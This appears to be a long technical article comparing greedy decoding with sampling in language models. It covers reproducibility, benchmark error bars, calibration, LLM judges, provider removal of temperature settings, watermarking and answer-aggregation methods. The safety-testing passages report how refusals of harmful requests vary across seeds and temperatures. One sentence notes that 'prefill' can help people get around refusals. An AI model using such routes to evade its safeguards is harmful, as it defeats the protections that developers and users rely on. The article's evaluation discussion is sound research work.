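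Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages (the files that let others check a study), and guidance for authors and journal data editors. They say that exact reproduction is generally impossible with proprietary services. Open models give researchers more control, but only if they keep the full hardware and software set-up the same. The tests above suggest recording the service as well as the model name, the dates of the requests, the number format, the GPU and the server settings. Saving the raw outputs would let other researchers rerun the regressions even if they couldn't regenerate the data.

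### Sampling with a fixed seed

If the model computes the same probabilities on every run, sampling with a fixed seed is as repeatable as greedy decoding. A researcher could use seeds 1 to 100 to get a hundred varied responses and reproduce each one later. On a shared server, each request would need its own stream of random numbers, or other users' requests could change which numbers it gets.

If the arithmetic varies, seeded sampling can be less repeatable than greedy decoding. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 in one run and 0.701 in the next. Greedy decoding picks "yes" both times. Seeded sampling changes its answer if the random number falls between 0.7 and 0.701, which has a 0.1% chance. Over 1,000 such choices, the chance of at least one change is 63%.

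## What can a single greedy answer hide?

A single greedy answer can hide how close the model was to giving a different one, because a 51% preference produces the same output as a 99% one. The answer repeats on every run because of the decoder, and the model is just as uncertain as it would be under sampling. People may mistake this repetition for a sign that they can rely on the answer.

### A score that never changes

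Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the model answers with a single token. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70 of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30. Sampling gets 54% right on average (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Greedy decoding gets the first 70 right and the other 30 wrong, so it scores 70% on every run.

The spread between greedy runs is zero, but a different set of 100 questions would probably give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for this uncertainty when each answer is either right or wrong:

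standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(s(1 − s) / n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 70% on 100 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Rerunning the test can't reveal this uncertainty because every run uses the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this uncertainty data noise, and calls the variation between repeated answers to one question prediction noise.

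Greedy decoding removes the prediction noise, but it can increase the data noise. Miller splits the variance of a test score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

In the example, the two decoders compare as follows:

| | Variance between questions | Variance within a question | Standard error, one answer each | Standard error, many answers each |
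|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.0084 | 0.24 | 5.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Greedy | 0.21 | 0 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |

Greedy decoding turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into scores of 1 and 0, which makes the questions look far more different than they are. A tester who samples can reduce the error to 0.9 points by averaging many answers to each question, but with greedy decoding only more questions would help. The two rows estimate different quantities, though, since one is for a product that samples and the other for a product that decodes greedily. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

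Real greedy tests have the same problem. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports 95% intervals of about ±6 points on two sets of 229 and 254 questions, and of ±3 points or less on two sets of more than 1,200. These intervals were too wide to show that any of the methods compared was better than another.

The true uncertainty may be larger still. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formulas don't work well with fewer than a few hundred questions. As an extreme example, if a model gets all 100 questions on a test right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that is wrong 3% of the time would get a perfect score on about one in 20 such tests.

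### Changing the wording

Suppose rewording one question lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.45. Sampling is then right 45% of the time instead of 60%, but greedy decoding goes from always right to always wrong. If the new wording had lowered the probability to 0.51, the greedy answer wouldn't have changed, even though the probability had fallen most of the way to the point where it would.

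In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with deterministic decoding on two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question several times, then threw out versions that were too similar to the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning.

Rewording the problems usually changed overall accuracy by less than 5 points, but it changed many individual answers. For example, GPT-3.5 got 80.6% of GSM8K problems right in their original wording, and taking its most common answer across all the wordings gave 82.1%. Yet these two methods gave different answers on 12.7% of the problems. In the worst case across all models and tests, 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results.

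Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 23% of questions changed their correctness label, but a changed label doesn't always mean that a correct answer was gained or lost, because the factual questions have separate labels for "incorrect" and "not attempted". GPT-3.5's label changed on 21.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but it got only 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote. At most 15.9% of the questions can therefore have gained or lost a correct answer, and the other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly, since human checkers agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

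Other studies found larger falls in accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded school science questions, although some wrong answers became right. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models and found that few kept their original accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the models had seen the original questions during training, which would make the original scores too high. The second paper found slightly more of these falls on older benchmarks, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

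### Do the model's probabilities reveal its uncertainty?

If a service shows token probabilities, a user can check how much probability the model gave its greedy answer. In the 100-question example, the chosen answer has a probability of 0.6 every time, so the user could see that every answer is uncertain but not which 30 are wrong.

Such a warning is useful only if the model is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers with a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. The model in the example is slightly underconfident, because its top answers are right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration by sampling many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered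 in a word or a sentence. Chat models weren't reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned in writing before answering.

Their explanation starts with the base model, which learns to predict its training text. If it were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, it could predict that text better by moving some probability to other answers. Training should find this easy improvement if the model can tell in advance which answer it is likely to give, but a model that has to work through a problem first often can't. Reward training has a different goal and can favour always giving the likelier answer, however small its lead, as with the yes-or-no reward described earlier.

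Written reasoning can also hide uncertainty about the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 sampled solutions give the answer 12 and the other 40 give 15. The reasoning in each solution determines the final number before the model writes it, so that number may have a probability of 99.9% in every solution. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model follows, and a single greedy solution doesn't show it.

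*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that reward training can't fix the model's overconfidence because it can only reinforce solutions the model already produces, and those already put a very high probability on the final answer. In the paper's tests, GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the model overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration.

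*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B became more accurate and more confident during reward training, including on problems it got wrong. The model was already very overconfident before this training, and a measure of its overconfidence rose moderately, from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Automatic judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, usually at temperature zero so that the verdicts are repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, compared with as little as 70% at temperature 1.

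*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on one cloud service. On the 500 requests in Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, while the least stable judge changed 9.7%. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed 4.9%, but the changes mostly cancelled out. The same models ranked at the top in all ten of its runs, though adjacent models in the middle of the ranking sometimes swapped places.

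The choice of test prompts mattered more. Of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in Gemini's rankings, four to six were too close to separate statistically, mostly because each benchmark contains a limited number of prompts, a problem that would remain even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

The choice of judge also affected the results. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. Gemini confirmed 12 of these expectations in every run, but only 8 held up with every judge that assessed them. Someone who reran Gemini ten times would therefore have been confident about four results that another judge did not confirm. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar difference at temperature 1, where repeated verdicts from the same judge agreed 86% of the time and verdicts from different judges agreed 76% of the time.

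A language model that marks essays can give repeatable scores that are wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that the cheaper judges gave almost the same scores every time at temperature zero, but that judges in general were "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Some were consistently harsher than others, and changing the temperature hardly affected how harsh they were. On all but one of four sets of essays, the best judge's errors were at least as large as the usual disagreement between two trained human markers.

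Lowering the temperature may not make a judge consistent about a single pair of answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this inconsistency in two Qwen models at five temperatures. On the harder test, the smaller model's inconsistency score was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

### Behaviour that appears once in 100 responses

Suppose a model does something undesirable in 1% of its sampled responses to a request. Greedy decoding may never produce this behavior, because at each step some other token is more probable. A tester who samples 100 responses has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer then releases the model with sampling, a million responses to that request will include about 10,000 instances of the behavior.

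For requests with different probabilities, the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this formula to estimate risks that a small test would miss. They estimate the probability that each request would produce a bad response, rather than recording only whether a response was bad. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, their estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A test that records only greedy responses can't provide these probabilities.

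A greedy test can detect some rare behaviour. The overall rate might be 1% because one request in 100 produces the behaviour almost every time. Greedy decoding would then produce it too, and a greedy test of 100 random requests would have the same 63% chance of including at least one such request.

Whether a model refuses a request can vary from one response to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests where the label wasn't the same for all five seeds.

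| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.9% | 12.0% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% |

Across all 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. The seed should make no difference at temperature zero, so Larsen attributes those changes to the server's arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling.

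The models complied least often at temperature 1, so the results don't mean that sampling made them more harmful on average. The lower rate may be because some of those responses were too incoherent to count as compliance. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is less obvious whether the model should refuse. Of the 112 requests in that group, 89% had unstable labels for Llama, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

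### The argument in "Stochastic CHAOS"

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue that deterministic inference is harmful. They are responding to Thinking Machines Lab, whose work on server arithmetic made greedy outputs identical. They make four claims:

- Testing a single fixed answer to each question rewards models for memorising the benchmark.
- Greedy decoding hides abilities that appear only across many samples.
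- It reduces many possible lines of reasoning to one.
- It makes models look safer than they are.

The test of the first claim covered 17 models on four older language tasks and on reworded versions of the same questions. GPT-4o kept 87% to 93% of its original accuracy on the reworded questions with sampling, and 75% to 84% with greedy decoding. In the test of the second claim, models had to detect sentiment and sarcasm in online reviews and comments, and most scored 8 to 22 points higher with sampling than with greedy decoding.

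In both experiments, however, "sampling" means taking the most common of 10 or 16 sampled answers, while greedy decoding produces only one. The gains could come from combining many answers, so they aren't evidence that a single sampled answer is better. In most of the earlier comparisons, a single sampled answer was slightly less accurate than a greedy one.

Even for a majority vote, gains of up to 22 points are surprising. In the 100-question example, a vote across enough samples would pick the most probable answer to every question, as greedy decoding does, so both would score 70%. Voting can score higher than greedy decoding when several wordings or lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, but this is unlikely to help much when the answer is a short label such as "sarcastic".

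The paper also appears unfinished. The caption of one figure showing these gains includes the word "Placeholder", and the text describes what a model "may" score. For Llama 3 8B, the text gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 for four results, then lists two of them as 0.80 and 0.86. The gains are smaller for the strongest open model, Llama 3 70B (about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm), than for Llama 2 13B (15 and 18).

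The argument also conflates greedy decoding with repeatable computation, though Joshi and colleagues separate them at the start. Sampling is also repeatable when the arithmetic and seeds are fixed, so a developer could rerun a 16-sample vote and get the same result. The experiments are therefore evidence against relying on one greedy answer, but not against Thinking Machines Lab's work.

The claim about memorisation relies on the history of GLUE, a benchmark that models mastered within about two years, partly by learning shortcuts. But a model can learn shortcuts to a fixed set of questions regardless of how it picks its answers, so new questions would address the problem more directly than sampling.

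The safety claim is more convincing for products that use sampling, because a greedy test can miss behaviour that their users will see. Joshi and colleagues also accept that deterministic modes are "indispensable" for tasks such as debugging and checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

### When a greedy test is the right one

If a company uses greedy decoding in its product, it should test the model that way. In the 100-question example, users would get right answers to about 70% of similar questions, so a sampled score of 54% would understate the product's accuracy. Repeated runs would add little. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy run agreed with the verdict from several runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single run at temperature 1. The company would still need to test many questions and wordings.

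A greedy test can rank the wrong model first for a product that uses sampling. In Song and colleagues' 2024 comparison, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding. With sampling, Llama-3-8B won by 18.4 to 16.1.

Greedy decoding also makes it easier to trace the effect of a software change. Suppose a developer edits a program's instructions to the model and reruns the 100-question test. With one sampled answer per question, two runs would typically differ by several points even if the edit had no effect (the standard deviation of the difference is 6.9 points). With greedy decoding on a server whose arithmetic doesn't vary, any difference must come from the edit. But the edit may only have moved a probability from 0.51 to 0.49, so the developer still has to find out whether the change matters.

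*Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, an essay that supports deterministic inference for research and audits, warns that a failure that happens every time can start to look like expected behaviour. A greedy test can also miss errors. It would pass Qwen2-7B on the karate question every time, even though most of the model's sampled answers were wrong.

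## Why is greedy decoding used, and why are providers withdrawing the option?

People choose greedy decoding when they want a program to behave the same way each time, or when a task has one right answer and random draws would mostly add mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic and Google stopped offering it on their new models. OpenAI had already restricted it on its reasoning models. The three companies' guides state these rules without giving a reason for them.

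### What people use it for

The case for greedy decoding is strongest in classification and data extraction. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 customer emails into categories. For 9,500 of them, it gives the right category a probability of 0.93. For the other 500, it gives the right category 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7. Sampling mislabels about 1,015 emails, while greedy decoding mislabels 500. But greedy decoding mislabels the same 500 every time, so rerunning the job won't reveal the errors.

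Google used to recommend low temperatures for this kind of work. The documentation for Firebase, its platform for app developers, suggested starting at 0.2 for most uses and described temperature zero as always selecting the highest-probability response. The last description is a common mistake, since greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable response.

Structured output was once another good reason to use greedy decoding. Many programs need the model to reply in JSON, a data format in which one misplaced bracket can make the whole reply unreadable. If a sampled reply has a 0.1% chance at each of 500 steps of including a token that breaks the format, 39% of replies will fail. Greedy decoding avoids this if a valid token always ranks first. But providers now offer output schemas, which typically block every token that would break the required format, so greedy decoding adds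 little.

Greedy decoding helps less than people expect with regression tests, which check that a software change hasn't broken anything. A test that compares whole replies word for word would almost always fail under sampling. It can also fail under greedy decoding (temperature zero), because a busy server's arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. If each of 200 tests has a 0.5% chance of a changed reply, 63% of test runs will contain at least one false alarm. Tests that check what the output does, such as whether generated code runs, avoid most of these alarms under both greedy decoding and sampling.

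Companies may also want an audit trail for decisions such as turning down a loan. Getting the same answer when they rerun a request is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the decision was right, and they can rerun the request only while the model is available. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that it retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 15 June, two months after announcing the date, and that requests to them now return an error. A saved copy of the original request and reply is better evidence than a rerun. Retiring models also makes research harder to replicate, although Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to those two.

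Finally, greedy decoding reduces the compute needed to run benchmarks. A 500-question test takes 500 responses with greedy decoding and 8,000 with 16 samples per question, a large difference when each response is thousands of tokens long. Using greedy decoding doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 questions.

### A comparison score for training

Some training methods use greedy decoding to judge sampled responses. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues introduced the idea in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016). For each picture, their model wrote one caption by sampling and one by greedy decoding, then changed its weights in proportion to

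(r(sampled) − r(greedy)) × ∇ log p(sampled)

Here r is the score of a caption, and ∇ log p(sampled) is the direction of change that makes the sampled caption more probable. If the greedy caption scores 0.7, a sampled caption that scores 0.9 gets a weight of +0.2 and becomes more probable, while one that scores 0.5 gets −0.2 and becomes less probable. Without the subtraction, training would make both captions more probable. The method raised the best score on a standard captioning test from 104.9 to 114.7.

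The method still maximises the average reward of sampled responses, not the reward of the greedy response. Subtracting the greedy score leaves the average update unchanged, because the score doesn't depend on the sampled response and ∇ log p averages to zero over the model's own samples. The subtraction only makes the updates less noisy, as long as the greedy score is close to the average reward.

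*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to RLHF. The standard algorithm at the time, PPO, trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. ReMax replaced that prediction with the greedy response's reward, which cut memory use by about 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

When the reward is a correctness check, the greedy answer's score can be a poor baseline. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of samples but its greedy answer is wrong. The greedy score is then 0, so subtracting it has no effect. GRPO instead subtracts the average score of a group of samples, which would be about 0.6. GRPO and similar methods are now much more common than ReMax, though the open-source training library verl offers ReMax too.

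### What changed in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that this model and later ones return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The release notes confirm this for Opus 4.8, released in May, and Sonnet 5, released in June. They also warn that the settings can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October.

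Google first advised users to leave the temperature of Gemini 3 models at 1.0. Then the temperature control stopped working for some models in AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying them out, although users in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* reported that programs could still change the setting. In July, Google announced that two new models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k value in a request, and that future generations will return an error instead. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the guide to a later model, still tells developers to remove the settings.

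OpenAI's restriction is older. Users who compiled a table of its models in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* found that its reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, including o3-mini from January 2025. Its current rule depends on the model:

| Model | Can the user set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |

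The first row comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* and the other two from its *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove the settings unless the reasoning effort is "none". Only the models in the last row accept "none".

OpenAI also withdrew access to token probabilities under the same conditions. This may matter more than losing greedy decoding, because users could tell from the probabilities when a model only slightly favored one answer over another.

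Rejecting a temperature setting disrupts applications, but the error is easy to see. When Opus 4.7 came out, the code editor Cursor kept sending it a temperature through Amazon's Bedrock service, so those requests failed, as a Cursor representative acknowledged in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. Google ignores the setting instead, which is harder to notice. As Schmalbach points out, the request stays valid while the application loses control that its developer expected to have.

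A developer can check for this by requesting a random digit many times at temperature zero. A mixture of digits would suggest that the service is still sampling. If the model normally returns 7 in 70% of samples, sampling would produce twenty 7s in a row only 0.08% of the time.

### Stated reasons and guesses

Anthropic recommends using prompts (written instructions) to steer its newer models. It also notes that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. That's true, but it's a weak argument for removing the setting, because imperfect repeatability can still be useful. In Suzuki's medical-device test, Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero often worded its answers differently but rarely changed its verdict.

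Google's July guide gives no reason for withdrawing the temperature setting. The closest explanation is a reply in *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, a thread on Google's developer forum, which says the control is locked intentionally because Google recommends the default temperature for Gemini 3 models. Google had separately warned that lower temperatures might cause looping. Neither statement explains why the setting should be removed for programs altogether.

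The companies may want to prevent loops and other failures in long reasoning. OpenAI's rule fits this explanation well, because some of its models accept a temperature setting when reasoning is off. Anthropic's rule fits less well, because Opus 4.7 rejects a temperature of zero even when written reasoning is off, which is the default.

Providers may also want to simplify support. Developers train and test a model under particular sampling conditions, and each additional setting creates more combinations that might go wrong. Security is another possible motive. When Google removed the sampling settings, it also removed "prefill", which let users write the beginning of the model's reply and can help people get around refusals. OpenAI may withhold token probabilities because they can help someone train a copy of a model. These are all guesses, and motives may have differed between companies.

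### Why the replacements aren't equivalent

Google suggests improving determinism by giving the model explicit rules for the task. For example, if a refund policy doesn't cover late deliveries, adding a rule about them may raise the probability of the right decision from 0.7 to 0.9. Two sampled runs would then disagree 18% of the time instead of 42%. Some disagreement remains because the rule changes the model's probabilities, but the decision is still sampled from them. Greedy decoding, on a server with repeatable arithmetic, would give the same decision every time with or without the rule.

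Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends JSON schemas or the thinking level "to control output determinism instead". A schema controls the form of a reply much more than its content. For example, it can require a "refund" field to be true or false, but the model may still return true on one run and false on the next.

Thinking levels, which Anthropic and OpenAI call effort, control how much reasoning a model does. More reasoning might lead most samples to the same conclusion, but it also involves more random choices. Less reasoning involves fewer, but may give worse answers. Anthropic describes effort as a trade-off between capability and cost, and makes no promise about repeatability.

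The meaning of an effort level can also change between models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 tends to think more at a given level than Opus 5 did, and its default is medium instead of high. Users can't turn its thinking off. Temperature zero, by contrast, has the same definition for every model, even if its effects differ.

### What developers object to

The longest complaint is *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a post on Google's forum by a paying customer, who argues that businesses need low temperatures for customer service, code and data extraction, and that researchers need them to reproduce results. The change also hurts creative users, who can no longer raise the temperature. The customer proposes, as a compromise, giving free users a limited range of settings and verified, paying developers the full range.

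The objection is most convincing for data extraction and classification, where users have lost an inexpensive way to avoid random errors. It's weaker for customer service, because customers rarely write identical messages. The author also claims that lower temperatures save money by shortening replies, but the post has no measurements of this, and a reasoning model that loops under greedy decoding would cost far more.

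As the post rightly points out, safety researchers can test a model at several temperatures to see how close it is to behaving badly, but outside researchers can't do this if the provider fixes the temperature. But when every user gets the default temperature, tests at that temperature match what users will see.

But one of its main commercial arguments is wrong. The author says Google is the only major provider to remove these controls and lists Claude Opus 4.8 as offering full control of temperature, but Opus 4.8 has rejected non-default temperatures since its launch in May. A customer who left Google over this would find a similar restriction at Anthropic and on several of OpenAI's models. In a reply, another developer reports moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that still accepts temperature and top-p.

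OpenAI faced the same complaints over GPT-5, which accepted only a temperature of 1. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone who used GPT-4.1 for role-play and world-building wrote that it had taken a while to find the right temperature for each project. Others objected to inconsistent rules. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user complained that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request doesn't mention reasoning, but GPT-5.5 rejects it, because the two models have different defaults.

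### Watermarks need random choices

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key estimate how likely it is that a particular model wrote a passage. European Union law has required AI providers to mark generated content since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published that month, explains how the company complies.

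When a model samples, a random number settles choices between words such as "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic replaces that random number with one that depends on a key and the last few words, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices follow the pattern it produces.

A simplified version of SynthID-Text shows why greedy decoding is a problem. At each step, the key and the preceding words give every token in the vocabulary a label of 0 or 1, as if by a coin toss. The software draws two tokens from the model's probabilities. If their labels differ, it keeps the one labelled 1, and otherwise it keeps either. In ordinary text, the labels average 0.5. In watermarked text they average

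1/2 + (1/4)(1 − Σ pᵢ²)

The sum is the chance that both draws produce the same token, leaving nothing to choose between. The table shows how many such choices a detector would need before the average rose five standard deviations above 0.5.

| Probabilities of the two possible tokens | Average label | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.625 | 400 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.545 | about 3,100 |
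| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.505 | about 255,000 |
| 1 and 0 (greedy decoding) | 0.5 | No number is enough |

The real method repeats this contest many times for each token, which strengthens the signal, but it still needs more than one possible token, and greedy decoding allows only one. A different kind of watermark could mark greedy text by altering the tokens' scores, but the decoder would then sometimes return a token that didn't originally have the highest score.

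The table also suggests that text from a model with very concentrated probabilities has a weaker watermark, even when the model samples. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for facts and code. For example, only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark can't affect the choice of word.

Watermarked text can still be repeatable. In a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key and the preceding words completely determine each choice of word. With the same key and prompt, and repeatable arithmetic, the model would write the same response every time, even though its choices would look random.

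Several older Claude models still accept sampling settings. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six of them, including Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes these settings. Claude's temperature runs from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1, so changing it can only make the output less random. The document also lists Opus 4.7 and later models, but without this warning.

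It's unclear whether Anthropic removed the settings to protect its watermark. The company may have planned ahead for the law, which took effect less than four months after Opus 4.7 came out. But Anthropic's article on watermarking doesn't mention the removal, and its migration guide doesn't give watermarking as a reason. OpenAI's restriction also began long before the deadline. Whatever the original motive, the marking requirement now gives providers a reason not to bring greedy decoding back.

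### Who can still decode greedily

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for download, so anyone who runs such a model can choose any decoder. No provider can withdraw greedy decoding from a copy that a user already has. The user can also keep the software and hardware unchanged, which makes open-weight models the best choice for research that others need to reproduce. But greedy decoding is still a bad idea for many open reasoning models because they tend to get stuck repeating the same text.

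Users of hosted models have fewer options. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let users set the temperature when reasoning is turned off, a setup that may suit simple classification. Some older Claude and Gemini models still let users set it too.

Providers will eventually retire the older hosted models. In September 2026, Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November and advised users to move to Sonnet 5.5. A company that depended on running Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero had two months to find another model or redesign its software to work with sampled output.

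## Can answers be made reliable without giving up variety?

When a question has a checkable answer, responses can be made reliable without giving up variety, but this takes more computation. Software can sample many responses, work out which answer they best support, and return one of the responses that reached it. The answer becomes more dependable, while the wording and reasoning can still vary. Open-ended writing has no single right answer for responses to agree on, so the task there is to get more variety from a model whose responses vary little, without making its writing worse.

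### Three ways to combine many samples

Majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency when they apply it to written reasoning, works like this:

1. Sample n responses to the same prompt.
2. Extract the final answer from each one.
3. Return the most common answer.

It costs n times as much as one response. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. Five independent samples give a correct majority if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68%. More samples help further, but only if the right answer is the more likely one:

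| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the model is more likely to give the wrong answer, so a larger vote makes that answer win more often. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with a probability below one half. If it has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, it still wins a large enough vote.

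When the answer is a single token, greedy decoding finds the most probable one in one response, so voting is unnecessary. Voting helps when several lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. In the earlier example, where the probability of a correct solution was split among three opening words, greedy decoding was always wrong. A vote among five sampled responses would be right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 would almost always be right.

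Best-of-n replaces the vote with a scorer:

1. Sample n responses.
2. Score each one, for example with a reward model or a set of software tests.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Best-of-n requires generating n responses and scoring each one. If the scorer never makes a mistake, one right response is enough. When each sample has a 0.4 chance of being right, five samples then succeed 92% of the time, compared with 32% for the vote. Real scorers make mistakes, though, and a mistake becomes more likely as n grows. Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right one. Best-of-5 returns such a response about 0.5% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

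The scorer can also be the model's own probability for each response, which requires no extra model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) tests two versions, one based on the total log-probability of a response and one on the average per token. The total favours short responses. For example, a 20-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.12, while a 300-token response with 0.99 per token has only 0.05. Ranking by total would therefore select the short response, even though the long one has the higher average.

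Minimum Bayes risk decoding suits text that a program can't sort into matching answers:

1. Sample n responses.
2. Measure how similar each one is to each of the others.
3. Return the one with the highest average similarity.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding requires n responses and up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five responses and 4,950 for a hundred. Suppose three summaries of an email say, in different words, that a meeting has moved to Tuesday, and two identical summaries say it is cancelled. A vote on exact wording picks "cancelled", because that wording appears twice and each of the others appears once. If the Tuesday summaries have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the other two, each has an average similarity of 0.55 to the other four summaries, while each "cancelled" summary averages 0.40. Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore picks a Tuesday summary. Like voting,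 it fails if most of the samples share the same mistake.

Voting on the final answer still lets the wording vary. If 70 of 101 solutions reach the answer 12, the software can return any of those 70 at random, so users see different explanations of the same result. Some of the 70 may have reached 12 by luck despite bad reasoning, and a vote on final answers can't detect that.

### Power sampling

Power sampling revises a response while writing it and needs no scorer. It aims at the power distribution, which sharpens the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. Karan and Du built a sampler for it that works in blocks of 192 tokens:

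1. Write the next block at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep either the new version or the old one, using a random choice that favours the more probable text.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then start the next block.

Step 3 uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method from statistics. It accepts the new version with probability

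min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^α × q(old) / q(new))

Here p is the model's probability for the text, α is the exponent (4 in most of the experiments), and q is the chance that the rewriting step would produce that version. The q terms correct for the rewriting step producing some versions more often than others. If α were 4 and the rewriting used temperature 1, the rule would reduce to the cube of p(new) / p(old), so it would accept a version half as probable as the old one one time in eight. With enough rewrites, the results follow the power distribution exactly.

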